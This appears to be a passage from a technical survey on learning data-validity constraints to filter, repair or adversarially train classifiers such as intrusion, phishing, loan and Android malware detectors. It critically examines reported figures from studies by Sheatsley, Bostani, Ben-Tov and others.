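$$\forall\, t, s \in r:\ \neg\,\big(P_1(t,s) \land P_2(t,s) \land \dots \land P_k(t,s)\big)$$

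Here *t* and *s* are different rows of the table *r*, and each *P* compares a value in one row with a value in the other using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. *EviDC* (2026) uses a definition that also allows comparing a value with a constant.

*Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a table of 15 people, their states, incomes and taxes. The expected rule is that within a state, whoever earns more pays more tax. The equivalent denial constraint forbids any pair of people in the same state where the one with the higher income pays the same tax or less. Two pairs violate it. In Washington, Julia earns $27,000 and pays $1,400, while Jimmy earns $24,000 and pays $1,600. In Illinois, Sarah earns more than Tim and pays the same.

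A method that insists on rules without exceptions has to discard this one or add conditions until it fits, such as that nobody involved has the name Julia or lives in Illinois. The result fits the table perfectly and is useless for anyone else. Livshits and colleagues therefore mine approximate constraints, which may have a limited share of exceptions. How they count exceptions matters:

| Rule | Pairs of rows that break it | Rows to remove before it holds |
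|---|---|---|
| Higher income means higher tax within a state | 2 of 210 (0.95%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| A zip code belongs to one state | 16 of 210 (7.6%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

With a tolerance of 5%, the tax rule passes if the miner counts pairs and fails if it counts rows. With a tolerance of 7%, the zip code rule passes only if the miner counts rows. The two percentages can differ far more in a large table. Suppose 10,000 rows form 5,000 couples, and the two rows in each couple conflict only with each other. At most 10,000 of roughly 100 million pairs, or 0.01%, break the rule, but half the rows would have to be removed for the rule to hold. Rows are the better unit for a defender because every row that breaks a rule may be a genuine input that the check would reject.

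The mining algorithm starts with a list of all permitted comparisons and records which ones hold for each pair of rows. It then looks for the smallest sets of comparisons that no pair, or almost no pair, satisfies in full. Each such set is a constraint. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows, and Livshits and colleagues note that an early algorithm could run for days on a million rows. They cut their own algorithm's running time by up to 90% by working from a sample of the table.

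A classifier's input is a single row, so it must be paired with another row before a denial constraint can apply to it. Ben-Tov and colleagues used rows from the training data. In the tax table, Sam lives in Washington, earns $49,000 and pays $6,800. When a new input is paired with Sam's row, the tax rule requires that anyone in Washington who earns more than $49,000 must pay more than $6,800. Other training rows give other checks, so combining a few thousand constraints with tens of thousands of rows would produce far too many. The team ranked constraints by brevity, support in the data and rate of violations, and kept only the highest-ranked ones, along with the training rows that fitted them best.

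Keeping more constraints makes the check stricter. On bank marketing records, 100 constraints with one partner each accepted 99.1% of genuine records and caught 7.1% of records altered to break a known rule, almost the same results as the theory of 51,000 clauses. With 7,000 constraints and 500 partners each, the check caught every altered record but accepted only 14.4% of genuine ones. The team settled on 5,000 constraints with one partner each, a setting between these extremes. Sets of the same size accepted 95.4% of genuine phishing-dataset records and 84.7% of genuine income records.

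Those acceptance rates are low because the tolerance applies to each constraint separately. The team allowed each one a violation rate of up to 1%, but a record must satisfy all 5,000, so the share of records rejected can far exceed 1%. On the phishing data, a defender using these constraints would reject 4.6% of genuine pages, about ten times the 0.45% that Sheatsley and colleagues measured for their clauses on the same dataset.

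### Arithmetic, and what experts know

Denial constraints compare values but do not add or multiply them. Ben-Tov and colleagues' miner learned that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but it missed subtler rules about the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. One rule the researchers wrote by hand limits the sum of two such proportions, which comparisons of single values can only approximate.

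*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, 2020) learns some arithmetic relationships by finding weighted sums of numerical features that hardly vary across the data. If total debt is always mortgage debt plus card debt, then total minus mortgage minus card is always zero, and any input for which it is not zero is suspect. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data, finds such sums among the low-variance components that analysts usually discard. The running time grows linearly with the number of rows and with the cube of the number of features.

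Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, applied a similar idea to sensor readings from water plants. They searched for a vector *c* such that the weighted sum *x*ᵀ*c* is close to zero for every normal reading *x*. On test data from a water treatment plant, the sum averaged 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. They then required the sum for each altered reading to stay below the mean plus one standard deviation of the normal sums. A defender who used this limit would reject about 16% of normal readings if the sums follow a bell curve. The anomalous readings came from a real plant, so they were possible, and a constraint that excludes them detects unusual behaviour more than invalid input.

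On loan data, by contrast, the sum averaged 0.0033 for both classes, and Nishad and colleagues relied on constraints that were already known. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, had identified ten relationships among the features in this data, seven of them non-linear. One is the formula for the instalment *I* on a loan of amount *L* at interest rate *R* per period over *T* periods:

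$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose an attacker changes only the instalment, to $320.80. The application is now contradictory, but checking its features in pairs would not detect this. A genuine loan of the same amount and length at 0.8% a month has an instalment of $320.80, so that figure looks normal alongside either the amount or the length. It also looks normal alongside the 1% rate, because a slightly smaller loan at that rate would have the same instalment. The contradiction can be detected only by checking all four values together.

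Constraints based on correlation would capture that larger loans have larger instalments, but would accept the altered application. Denial constraints could do better by requiring that the larger of two loans with the same rate and length has the larger instalment. This limits the instalment to the range between those of neighbouring loans in the data, which may be wide. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the instalment formula, because the formula is not linear in the rate or the length. An expert who knows how lenders calculate instalments can write the formula in one line, and it holds even for loans unlike any in the data.

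Simonetto and colleagues also identified 360 relationships for a botnet dataset and seven for Windows malware, including the rule that the number of listed imports cannot exceed the total the file reports. Such rules follow from how software computes the features, and an expert can often find them in the extraction code. Experts cannot supply other rules. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) traces the rules in network data to general principles, protocols and the specifics of each deployment. Textbooks cover the first two, but a company's network setup may be visible only in its traffic.

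Experts also write down rules that usually hold but have valid exceptions. One of the four rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues used to grade their constraints on the bank data, taken from earlier work by Deutch and Frost, is that a student is single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible. The percentage also overstates how well the rule fits students, because every client who is not a student satisfies it automatically. The exceptions are about 90 of 45,000 records, and all of them are students, who may be a small group. Any miner that tolerates 1% of exceptions across a whole table can have the same problem, since the exceptions may all fall on one minority of genuine users.

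### Choosing a learner

The form of the data settles most of the choice:

| Data | Suitable source of constraints | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| About ten features with few values each | Clauses that mention every feature | Contradictions in one or two features |
| Thousands of rare yes-or-no features | Correlations and an optimum-path forest | One-way rules, and rules that need three or more features |
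| Tables of numbers and categories with some faulty rows | Approximate denial constraints | Sums, products and exact formulas |
| Sensor readings tied together by physical laws | Weighted sums with low variance | Non-linear laws, and operating conditions absent from the data |
| Fields that software computes from other fields | Formulas written by experts | Habits of a particular network or group of users |

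A defender can combine constraints from several sources, as Nishad and colleagues did when they added a learned sum to the known constraints for traffic from medical devices. Each added constraint can raise the false rejection rate but never lower it, so it makes sense to start with exact formulas, which reject no genuine inputs if they are correct.

Correlations need the most suspicion, because features can be correlated for reasons unrelated to validity, such as the mixture of malware and benign apps in the training data. Suppose two features each occur in 90% of malware and 10% of benign apps, and are independent within each class. If 9% of the apps are malware, as in Bostani's training data, the correlation across all apps is still 0.37. The forest could group the two features, and the resulting constraint would partly describe what malware looks like. Computing the correlations separately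 for each class avoids this.

Rare features cause a different error. If one app contains 50 strings that no other app has, those strings form 1,225 pairs with a correlation of 1, all based on a single app. Selecting the most informative features removes many such strings, and requiring a minimum number of occurrences would remove the rest.

Shared code is harder to deal with. If thousands of developers include the same advertising library, all its system calls will occur together in thousands of apps. The correlation is strong and the sample is large, but Android does not require the combination, and the next version of the library may drop one of the calls. Bostani acknowledges that correlations can shift when the data do not represent current apps, and suggests relearning them continually and using expert knowledge. One can also test an important pair directly by building an app that has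 one feature but not the other. If the app installs and works normally, the dependency only reflects developers' habits, and an attacker can break it too.

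## Rejecting or repairing invalid inputs at prediction time

A filter in front of the classifier can reject or repair inputs that violate the constraint theory. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that adversarial examples that violate it pose no risk, because any vigilant system could discard them. Whether a filter adds any protection depends on how inputs reach it.

### Where the check sits

Suppose PGD finds that setting TCP flags in the feature vector of a malicious UDP flow would make an intrusion detector label it benign. The attacker can only send packets, not feature vectors, and UDP packets have no field for TCP flags, so the detector will never compute a feature vector for a UDP flow with those flags set. A filter that forbids this combination might therefore never reject anything, and the attack would fail without it.

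When the defender computes the features from a real object, the vector describes something that exists, so it satisfies every true constraint unless the extraction software is faulty. A filter that checks such vectors can stop an attack only if the learned constraints are tighter than the true ones. Otherwise, it helps only where attackers can bypass feature extraction and submit vectors directly.

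Direct submission happens when the classifier's input is the features themselves. A lender's website may pass the fields of an application form straight to a classifier, and an applicant can type in an instalment that doesn't match the amount, rate and length of the loan. A service that classifies traffic summaries uploaded by its customers has to trust whoever controls the customer's monitor. Bostani cites research arguing that attackers with access to a system's data-processing pipeline could use otherwise impossible changes. A filter helps in all these cases, but the defender can often prevent direct submission instead, by calculating the instalment itself or asking for the raw packets.

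Phishing and malware authors usually lack this access. *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a phishing detector that runs on the user's device, argues that real attackers prefer to edit the page itself in ways that work against many detectors, rather than target a specific model. The edited page exists, so its feature vector is valid.

Learned constraints can also be too strict, forbidding inputs that are possible. The theory learned from four observations of protocols and services forbids SSH over UDP because no such flow occurred in the data, but a program can carry remote-login traffic over UDP. If an intruder writes such a program and the classifier, which has never seen a flow like it, labels it benign, the filter rejects the flow and stops the attack. But it also rejects the flows of an administrator trying out a legitimate remote-login tool that runs over UDP. The filter is acting as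 an anomaly detector, since it rejects inputs that differ from past data even though they may be possible.

In symbols, let *V* be the set of vectors that real objects can produce and *A* the set that the theory accepts. When the defender extracts the features, the filter rejects exactly the inputs in

$$V \setminus A$$

which are the valid inputs that the theory does not accept. Strictly speaking, every rejection is then a mistake about validity, and a complete theory, which accepts all valid inputs, would never reject anything. The filter is useful only if the inputs in this set are mostly attacks.

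A wrong constraint can still give a useful warning. Fariha describes a model that predicts flight delays, trained on data that happened to contain only daytime flights. In these data, the arrival time minus the departure time is always close to the flight's duration, so the learned constraint was

$$-\epsilon_1 \le \text{arrival} - \text{departure} - \text{duration} \le \epsilon_2$$

with small values for both limits. A flight that leaves at 14:30, lands at 18:20 and takes 230 minutes gives exactly zero. One that leaves at 22:30 and lands at 06:10 after 458 minutes gives −1,438, because the clock passes midnight. The overnight flight is genuine, so the constraint is wrong about what is possible. But the model's average error on overnight flights was more than four times its error on daytime flights, so the constraint correctly identified inputs on which the model was unreliable. It did this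 without access to the model or to the true delays. For a defender, this is a reason to send unusual inputs to a person or a slower test instead of blocking them outright.

### Rejecting any input that breaks a rule

The simplest filter is hard rejection, which rejects any input that breaks even one constraint. For a theory made of clauses, the filter first finds which range each continuous value falls into, then checks that the input meets at least one condition in every clause.

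Checking an input against the constraints takes little compute. The intrusion theory has 5,330 clauses over 11 features, so checking a flow needs at most 58,630 lookups. During learning, Sheatsley and colleagues measured about 0.12 microseconds to test one sample against one clause. At that speed, checking a flow against every clause would take about 0.6 milliseconds, and checking a million flows a day would take about 11 minutes of computing.

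The defender also has to decide how to interpret a rejection. A malware scanner can treat a rejected app as malware. In the intrusion data, a flow can be ordinary traffic or one of four kinds of attack, and the defender cannot tell which from a violated clause. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network operators use violations to pick out flows that deserve attention, which analysts would then have to review.

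Hard rejection suits exact rules, such as the formula for a loan instalment. It suits learned rules less well, because one false rule is enough to reject a genuine input, and a theory may contain thousands of rules. The alternative is to score how far an input departs from the constraints and reject it only if the score exceeds some limit. Fariha does this for constraints on weighted sums of features. The score grows with the size of each violation and gives more weight to more important constraints.

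### Scoring how much of an app complies

Bostani uses a simpler score for Android apps, the constraint satisfaction rate (CSR). It is the share of an app's features whose dependencies are present:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{\text{features in the app that satisfy their dependencies}}{\text{all features in the app}}$$

A feature satisfies its dependencies if the app also contains every feature perfectly correlated with it and at least one other member of its group. The earlier example with 20 invented apps paired the SMS permission with the SMS call, and grouped the audio permission with two camera features. Suppose a malicious app that sends text messages also requests the audio permission to look more like a harmless app. Its two SMS features satisfy their dependencies, but the audio permission does not because the app has neither camera feature. Two of its three features comply, so its CSR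 is 67%. Two of the 20 genuine apps contain exactly these three features and get the same score.

Bostani rejects apps with a CSR below 92%. An app with 50 features can therefore have four that fail. Adding a feature never makes an existing one fail, because the rules only require other features to be present. If a malicious app has *n* features that all comply, and the attacker adds *m* features without companions, the CSR becomes

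$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

An attacker who adds 30 such features stays at 92% only if the app already has at least 345 that comply. The attacker can therefore hide more changes in a large app than in a small one. Small changes are also generally harder to detect, and Bostani found that lower perturbation budgets needed a higher threshold.

Before testing the filter, Bostani compared two attacks on a neural network that uses the same kind of features as the DREBIN malware detector. PGD changes the feature vector without regard to what an app can contain, while PiAttack transplants code from benign apps into malware so that the modified app still works. Each attack could add up to 30 features. On average, 73.8% of the features that PiAttack added satisfied the learned constraints, compared with 44.6% for PGD.

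The difference suggests that the constraints capture something about real apps. But PiAttack's apps are designed to work, so a dependency that they break is probably not a requirement of Android. About a quarter of the features PiAttack added broke a dependency, which is direct evidence that the learned constraints are tighter than the true ones. Bostani then looked for thresholds that separate the two attacks, and counted the filter as correct when it accepted PiAttack's examples, which means letting working, disguised malware through to the classifier.

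The main test used 5,000 benign apps, 1,000 malicious ones and versions of the malware altered by one of three attacks, again with a budget of 30 features:

| Attack | How it chooses changes | Altered malware detected | Genuine apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenDroid | Evolves them using the detector's scores | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| ShadowDroid | Trains a substitute detector and adds the features that matter most to it | 95.2% | 4.3% |
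| Grosse attack | Uses the detector's own gradients | 75.4% | 6.9% |

Bostani and colleagues report an average detection rate of 89.6%, but the three rates in the table average 89.4%. The false rejection rate should not depend on the attack if the genuine apps and the threshold stay the same, so the 4.3% presumably comes from a different sample or setting.

Without any defence, the neural network wrongly labelled 0.4% of benign apps as malware. If the defender treated every rejected app as malware, the filter's rejection rates for benign apps in the table would raise false alarms at least tenfold. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but let more altered malware through.

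The detection rates come from three attacks that chose features for their effect on the classifier and ignored the constraints. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to evade it by adding each feature together with a companion feature that satisfies the constraints. Bostani also doubts that working apps could produce all of the altered vectors. A scanner that extracts its own features will never receive a vector that no app can produce, so detecting such vectors adds no protection.

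Some of the changes are still possible in practice. An attacker can easily list extra permissions in an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, without adding any code that uses them. Android accepts such an app, but few genuine developers would request dozens of permissions their app doesn't use. The filter probably helps against this kind of padding, but the 89.6% figure does not show how much, because it combines possible and impossible changes.

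### Repairing inputs with a logic solver

To project an invalid input onto the constraints, Sheatsley and colleagues use the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a classic method for finding values that make a logical formula true. Given an input that breaks at least one clause, their procedure works as follows:

1. For each feature, count the clauses that its current value satisfies.
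2. Free the 20% of features that satisfy the fewest clauses, and hold the rest at their current values. With the 11 features of the intrusion data or the 10 of the phishing data, this frees two.
3. Choose a value for one free feature and simplify the clauses. Whenever a clause has only one condition left that could satisfy it, adopt that condition immediately.
4. If nothing can satisfy some clause any more, go back and try a different value.
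5. Stop when all clauses hold and return the new values. If no combination works, report that there is no repair within the budget.

Changing a value that satisfies few clauses risks violating few others. The 20% limit keeps the search short and the repaired input similar to the original. For a continuous feature, the solver chooses a range, and the procedure moves the value to the nearest edge of that range.

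In the protocol and service theory, NTP over TCP breaks the clause "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". If the solver may change only the protocol, the only repair is NTP over UDP. If it may change only the service, it can choose SSH or DNS over TCP. All three repairs are valid, and each changes one feature. Nothing in the theory shows which one the sender intended, and the count in step 1 does not help here either, because each value satisfies one clause.

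DPLL returns a valid input, but not necessarily the nearest one. Ben-Tov and colleagues get closer to a minimal change using Z3, a modern solver. They search for the smallest share of features, up to 50%, that can be changed to make the input valid, and they limit how far the values may move. A defender whose data has few features could do without a solver. The 11 features of the intrusion data have only about 10,000 combinations of ranges, so a program can list them all and pick the nearest valid one. That is impossible for an Android detector with 10,000 yes-or-no features.

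Some inputs cannot be repaired. PGD changes many features at once, and two free features may be too few to satisfy all the clauses it violates. On the phishing data, Sheatsley and colleagues found no valid assignment within the budget for about 40% of PGD's examples. Projection succeeded nearly 100% of the time with an attack that changes one feature at a time. A defender who repairs inputs therefore still needs a rule for those the solver cannot fix, and rejecting them is the natural choice.

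Sheatsley and colleagues used this procedure to model an attacker who has to submit valid inputs, rather than as a repair step for defenders. PGD produces an adversarial example, the solver makes it valid, and they check whether the classifier still misclassifies it. They kept the budget small partly so that the repair would not undo the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues use projection for the same purpose, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses their attack, including the solver, to test another family of classifiers.

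A defender who runs the same algorithm wants the opposite result and has less information. The attacker knows the original input and its true class. Sheatsley and colleagues used this knowledge during projection to keep each feature within the range observed for that type of attack. An attacker can also try several valid repairs and keep one that evades the classifier. The defender sees only the altered input, does not know its class, and has to accept whatever the solver returns.

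Repair can therefore help an attack succeed. In the earlier loan application with the falsified instalment, a solver could restore consistency by correcting the instalment or by lowering the interest rate to 0.8%. Both repairs change one field, but the lower rate fits the false instalment and may make the loan look safer than it is. A general solver does not distinguish source fields from derived ones. A lender who knows the formula should treat the amount, rate and length as given, check them against the contract and recalculate the instalment.

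Repair can do less harm than rejection when a false rule catches a legitimate flow. Rejection blocks the flow, whereas repair changes a feature or two and the classifier may still label it correctly. Sheatsley and colleagues' main experiments cannot show how often repaired genuine inputs are labelled correctly, because they sent no genuine inputs to the solver. A defender could find out by learning the theory from training data alone, repairing the genuine test inputs that violate it, and checking whether the classifier still labels them correctly.

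### False rejections and rules that describe attacks

Sheatsley and colleagues measured false rejection rates of 1.7% on the intrusion data (401 of 22,544 test flows) and 0.45% on the phishing data (14 web pages). With so few pages rejected, the phishing rate could easily have been somewhat higher or lower with a different sample. The researchers take the results as a sign that the rules generalise, since at least 60% of PGD's examples broke the rules after more than ten steps of the attack.

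The count of 401 rejected flows in the intrusion data does not separate ordinary traffic from attacks. The rejections would help an intrusion detector if most of these flows were attacks, but would only do harm if most were ordinary traffic. Anyone who measures false rejections for a real filter should therefore report the two groups separately.

An average false rejection rate also doesn't show which users and programs are affected. False rejections fall on those that the training data represent poorly. If a company's backup software produces an unusual flow every night, a filter with a clause that wrongly excludes that flow will reject it each time, even if the overall rate is below 2%.

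A filter can go wrong when it enforces rules that describe attacks rather than the network, as with the rule that Sheatsley and colleagues traced to probe attacks. In the data, when connections to a particular service had TCP handshake errors, those connections were spread across many destination machines, because a probe tries one machine after another. The data contained no handshake errors concentrated on one machine, so the algorithm kept a rule against them.

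Used as a filter, this rule would let typical probes through, because they satisfy it, and could reject legitimate traffic. For example, if a mail server crashes and the computers in an office keep trying to connect to it, their flows have handshake errors, all with the same destination, so the filter may reject them. The rule is acceptable only if the classifier recognises the probes and the defender can tolerate a burst of false rejections during a server failure.

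Sheatsley and colleagues learned from malicious and ordinary flows together, so their theory accepts the probes in the data. A defender who extracts features from real traffic can benefit only from anomaly detection, and so might do better to learn from ordinary traffic alone. The theory would then reject malicious flows that ordinary traffic does not resemble. Nishad and colleagues took this approach with the water plants, deriving constraints from normal readings only. The drawback is that the theory may become stricter towards ordinary traffic, and cannot become more lenient, because learning from fewer observations can never delete more clauses.

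### Keeping the theory up to date

Traffic changes even without attacks. New software produces combinations that were absent from the data used to learn the theory, so false rejections increase. When old services disappear, the theory still accepts combinations that genuine users no longer produce.

Bostani measured how much such change affects Android classifiers. The undefended neural network's accuracy fell from 96.4% on the older test set to 89.1% on 15,000 apps released between 2020 and 2022. Bostani did not run the constraint filter on the newer apps, so the false rejection rates of 4.3% to 6.9% apply only to the older ones. Rates on current apps could well be higher, since new versions of Android and of popular libraries change which features occur together.

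Sheatsley and colleagues propose that operators set a limit on the share of inputs that violate the constraints, and treat a higher rate as a sign that traffic patterns have changed. Fariha similarly combines the violation scores of individual records to measure how far a whole dataset has drifted. A wave of attacks would also raise both measures, so someone has to look at a sample of the rejected inputs. If they come from many ordinary machines that installed an update in the same week, the constraints are probably out of date.

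A new genuine observation deletes the outdated clauses that it breaks, but to restore a clause, the defender needs a record of which observations broke it. The protocol and service example shows why. Suppose the network stops carrying DNS over TCP, and the defender retires that observation. It had broken three clauses:

| Clause that DNS over TCP breaks | Does another observation break it? | After retirement |
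|---|---|---|
| UDP, or SSH | No | Restored |
| UDP, or SSH or NTP | No | Restored |
| UDP, or NTP | Yes, SSH over TCP | Still deleted |

With the two restored clauses, the theory rejects DNS over TCP and still accepts SSH over TCP. If the defender also restored the third clause, it would wrongly reject SSH over TCP.

The record that Sheatsley and colleagues propose has to list every clause that each observation violates, including clauses that an earlier observation already removed. In the example, SSH over TCP came first and deleted "UDP, or NTP", so a log of actual deletions would not show that DNS over TCP violates this clause too. If the defender later retired SSH over TCP and relied on that log, they would restore the clause, and the theory would then reject genuine DNS traffic over TCP.

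A more compact solution is to keep one counter for each candidate clause, recording how many current observations break it. A new observation adds one to the counter of every clause it breaks, and retiring an observation subtracts one from the same counters. A clause is in force whenever its counter is zero. For the intrusion data, the defender needs about 10,000 counters and must also store the observations to retire them later. Each update has to test every candidate clause instead of only the surviving ones, but would still take about a millisecond.

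The defender also has to decide which new inputs count as observations. If the system learned automatically from all incoming traffic, every rejected flow would delete the clauses that had rejected it. Under Sheatsley and colleagues' definition, even a malicious flow counts as valid once a network has carried it. An attacker could then get a rejected flow accepted just by sending it again. To prevent this, someone has to confirm that a rejected input came from a legitimate source before the algorithm learns from it.

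## Using learned constraints in training

Developers can also use learned constraints to choose examples for adversarial training, then deploy the classifier without a filter. A wrong constraint makes some training examples less useful, but it never blocks a genuine app or network flow. This approach also suits malware scanners and other detectors that extract their own features, because it prepares them for altered inputs that could actually exist.

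### The min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training data as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here *δ* is the change to the input, *S* is the set of changes within the budget, *f* is the classifier with parameters *θ*, and 𝔼 is the average over the data *D*. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate the solution with an attack such as PGD. They attack the current model, then adjust its parameters to label the altered inputs correctly. They repeat these steps because the adjusted model has new weak points.

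With a constraint theory, the inner search covers only *C*, the subset of changes in *S* that satisfy the constraints. The worst change in *C* can't be worse than the worst change in *S*. A model that withstood every change within the budget would therefore also withstand every valid one, which seems to make the constraints unnecessary.

They can still help because a model rarely withstands everything. Let *R*ₛ(*θ*) be the average worst-case loss over *S*, and *R*꜀(*θ*) the same over *C*. If *θ*ₛ and *θ*꜀ are the parameters that minimise each, then

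$$R_C(\theta_C) \;\le\; R_C(\theta_S) \;\le\; R_S(\theta_S)$$

The left-hand inequality means that training on valid changes protects against valid attacks at least as well as training on all changes. A model trained on all changes may give up some of that protection to resist inputs that could never occur.

This argument assumes exact optimisation and applies only to the training data. It also assumes that real attacks stay inside *C*. If the learned constraints exclude something attackers can do, the model never trains on it. This is a concern for Bostani's Android dependencies, because PiAttack's working apps violated some of them.

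### Adding features with their companions

Bostani applies the constraints only to the features that an attack adds, since many genuine apps already break a few. The attack only adds features to malware, and it generates each training example as follows:

1. Run PGD on a malicious app. Let features take fractional values for now, so that the attack can follow the gradient.
2. Rank the features by how much PGD raised them, and keep the top *ε*, where *ε* is the budget.
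3. Take the highest-ranked feature. Bundle it with every feature perfectly correlated with it, and with the member of its group that helps the attack most.
4. Add the bundle to the app if it fits in the remaining budget. Otherwise skip it.
5. Continue down the list.

For detectors that use counts, Bostani's regression model supplies a plausible count for each companion.

Suppose a malicious app has none of the five features from the earlier example, and PGD rates their value to the attack at 0.9 for the SMS call, 0.7 for the audio permission, 0.4 for the camera call, 0.1 for the SMS permission and 0.05 for the camera permission. The budget is three features. Ordinary PGD adds the top three, including an SMS call without the permission it needs. Bostani's method adds the SMS call together with its permission. It then skips the audio permission, because adding it with its best companion, the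 camera call, would bring the total to four. It skips the camera call for the same reason.

The result has two added features with a total value of 1.0, compared with 2.0 for ordinary PGD. Satisfying the constraints therefore makes the attack weaker. In a preliminary check, Bostani found that the detector still assigned these examples a much higher confidence of being benign than it assigned the original malware.

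CAPGD, one of the attacks *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses to compare models on tabular data, offers another way to limit the inner search. It penalises broken constraints during the search and also projects onto them. It can accept a small violation in one step to make progress in the next, whereas Bostani's method fixes the example once, after PGD has finished.

### Results on four Android detectors

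Bostani trained four neural networks, each on a different set of app features. DREBIN uses 10,000 yes-or-no features of several kinds, DroidAPIMiner uses 337 that record system calls, and RAMDA uses 269 that another neural network helped to derive. R-PackDroid uses 2,155 counts of system components.

Each network went through three kinds of adversarial training, all based on PGD with the same budget. Norm-bounded training limits only the size of the change. Training with non-uniform perturbations, a method by Erdemir and colleagues, lets PGD change features more if they correlate strongly with the label. This method uses the data to determine which features matter, but not how they relate to each other. The third kind uses the learned constraints.

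The test attack was PiAttack, which transplants code and had full access to the detector. Bostani set each budget to the average number of features that PiAttack needed to fool the undefended detector. The table shows robust accuracy, averaged over five training runs. The norm-bounded figures for the last three detectors are calculated from the reported gains.

| Detector | Budget | Norm-bounded | Non-uniform | Learned constraints | Gain over norm-bounded | Gain over non-uniform |
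|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30 | 83.4% | 88.0% | 92.7% | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |
| DroidAPIMiner | 6 | 25.4% | 43.3% | 59.9% | 34.5 points | 16.6 points |
| RAMDA | 15 | 53.5% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 20.0 points | 11.1 points |
| R-PackDroid | 15 | 20.4% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 8.1 points | 3.1 points |

Bostani reports the gains as percentages, but they are percentage-point differences between two robust accuracies. On DREBIN, a gain of 9.3 points cuts the share of successful attacks by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.3%. On R-PackDroid, attacks still succeed more than 70% of the time after a gain of 8.1 points.

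Robust accuracy here is the share of malware caught before the attack that the detector still catches afterward, because Bostani altered only those samples. The trained DREBIN network catches 81.0% of unaltered malware, so out of 1,000 malicious apps it would catch about 810 before an attack and 751 after one. The norm-bounded version would catch about 664 after an attack, and the undefended one about 418.

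Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points compared with no defence, but five-sixths of the test apps were benign, so this average understates the effect on malware. The share of unaltered malware detected did not change on DREBIN, but it fell by 2.1 points on DroidAPIMiner and RAMDA and by 2.4 on R-PackDroid. Norm-bounded training led to similar declines, so most of the loss seems to come from adversarial training itself.

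The loss was greater on Bostani's newer apps, from 2020 to 2022:

| DREBIN network | Clean accuracy, newer apps | Robust accuracy, newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.1% | 32.0% |
| Norm-bounded | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| Non-uniform | 86.7% | 77.4% |
| Learned constraints | 85.2% | 80.2% |

The constrained network was still the most robust, but it made 3.9 more errors per hundred unaltered apps than the undefended network. On the older apps, the difference was 0.1. Bostani suggests that purely data-driven methods may make a model more sensitive to changes in the data. A defender should therefore check accuracy on the newest unaltered apps available before adopting this kind of training.

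Bostani also replaced PGD in the inner search with Sparse-RS, which changes features by random search. Against PiAttack with a budget of 30, the constraints again raised the DREBIN network's robust accuracy, from 52.0% to 59.9%, but the choice of attack mattered far more. Without the constraints, training with Sparse-RS was hardly better than the 51.6% achieved with no defence.

The constrained DREBIN network was much less robust against PGD than against PiAttack. This makes sense because its training covered combinations that the constraints permit, while PGD uses ones they forbid. If attackers can submit feature vectors directly, the defender should add a filter to catch the impossible combinations that training left out.

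On other tabular data, adversarial training can fail altogether. Simonetto and colleagues used an attack that respects the constraints to test five neural network designs on loan applications. Adversarial training raised one design's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%, but it lowered another's from 53.6% to 12.1% and reduced that design's clean accuracy from 66.4% to 15.6%.

### Retraining, and where 77.9% comes from

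Adversarial retraining is simpler than adversarial training. The developer generates a batch of adversarial examples once, adds it to the training data and trains the model again. This also works for models that do not learn in many small steps, such as the linear version of DREBIN that Bostani used here.

Bostani and colleagues report a 77.9% improvement in robustness against unknown app transformations, with up to 70 times faster training. Here a transformation is one piece of code for PiAttack to transplant. The team made some transformations available for retraining and kept others for the attacker. They then compared retraining on real altered apps with retraining on feature vectors, generated with or without the learned constraints:

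| Examples added to the training data | Retraining time | Robust accuracy, transformations used in retraining | Robust accuracy, all transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real altered apps | 110,543 s | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| 500 vectors, constrained | 224 s | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| 500 vectors, unconstrained | 187 s | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| About 10,000 vectors, constrained | 1,559 s | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| About 10,000 vectors, unconstrained | 952 s | 85.4% | 37.4% |

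The 77.9% is the difference in percentage points between 82.9% and 5.0%. The comparison is between about 10,000 constrained vectors and 500 real apps, so the difference reflects both the constraints and having 20 times as many examples. With 500 of each, the difference is 15.8 points. The effect of the constraints alone, measured by comparing constrained with unconstrained vectors, is 6.0 points with 500 examples and 45.5 points with 10,000.

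The comparison still has practical value because a developer has limited time and vectors are much faster to make. PiAttack takes about 221 seconds to produce one altered app, mostly to insert code and analyse the result, while a constrained vector takes less than half a second. The 70-fold figure compares 110,543 seconds (almost 31 hours) with 26 minutes. Neither time includes preparation, which can take over ten hours for the correlations and more than a week for collecting about 500 transformations. With these minimum times included, the advantage is roughly 19-fold.

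Retraining on real apps protected the detector only against the transformations used in retraining. Robust accuracy fell from 95.6% to 5.0% when the attacker could use others. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also reports that retraining an Android detector on one attack that edits real apps does not always protect it against another. But its results for feature-space examples were less encouraging than Bostani's, since detectors retrained on them did not become highly robust against edited apps.

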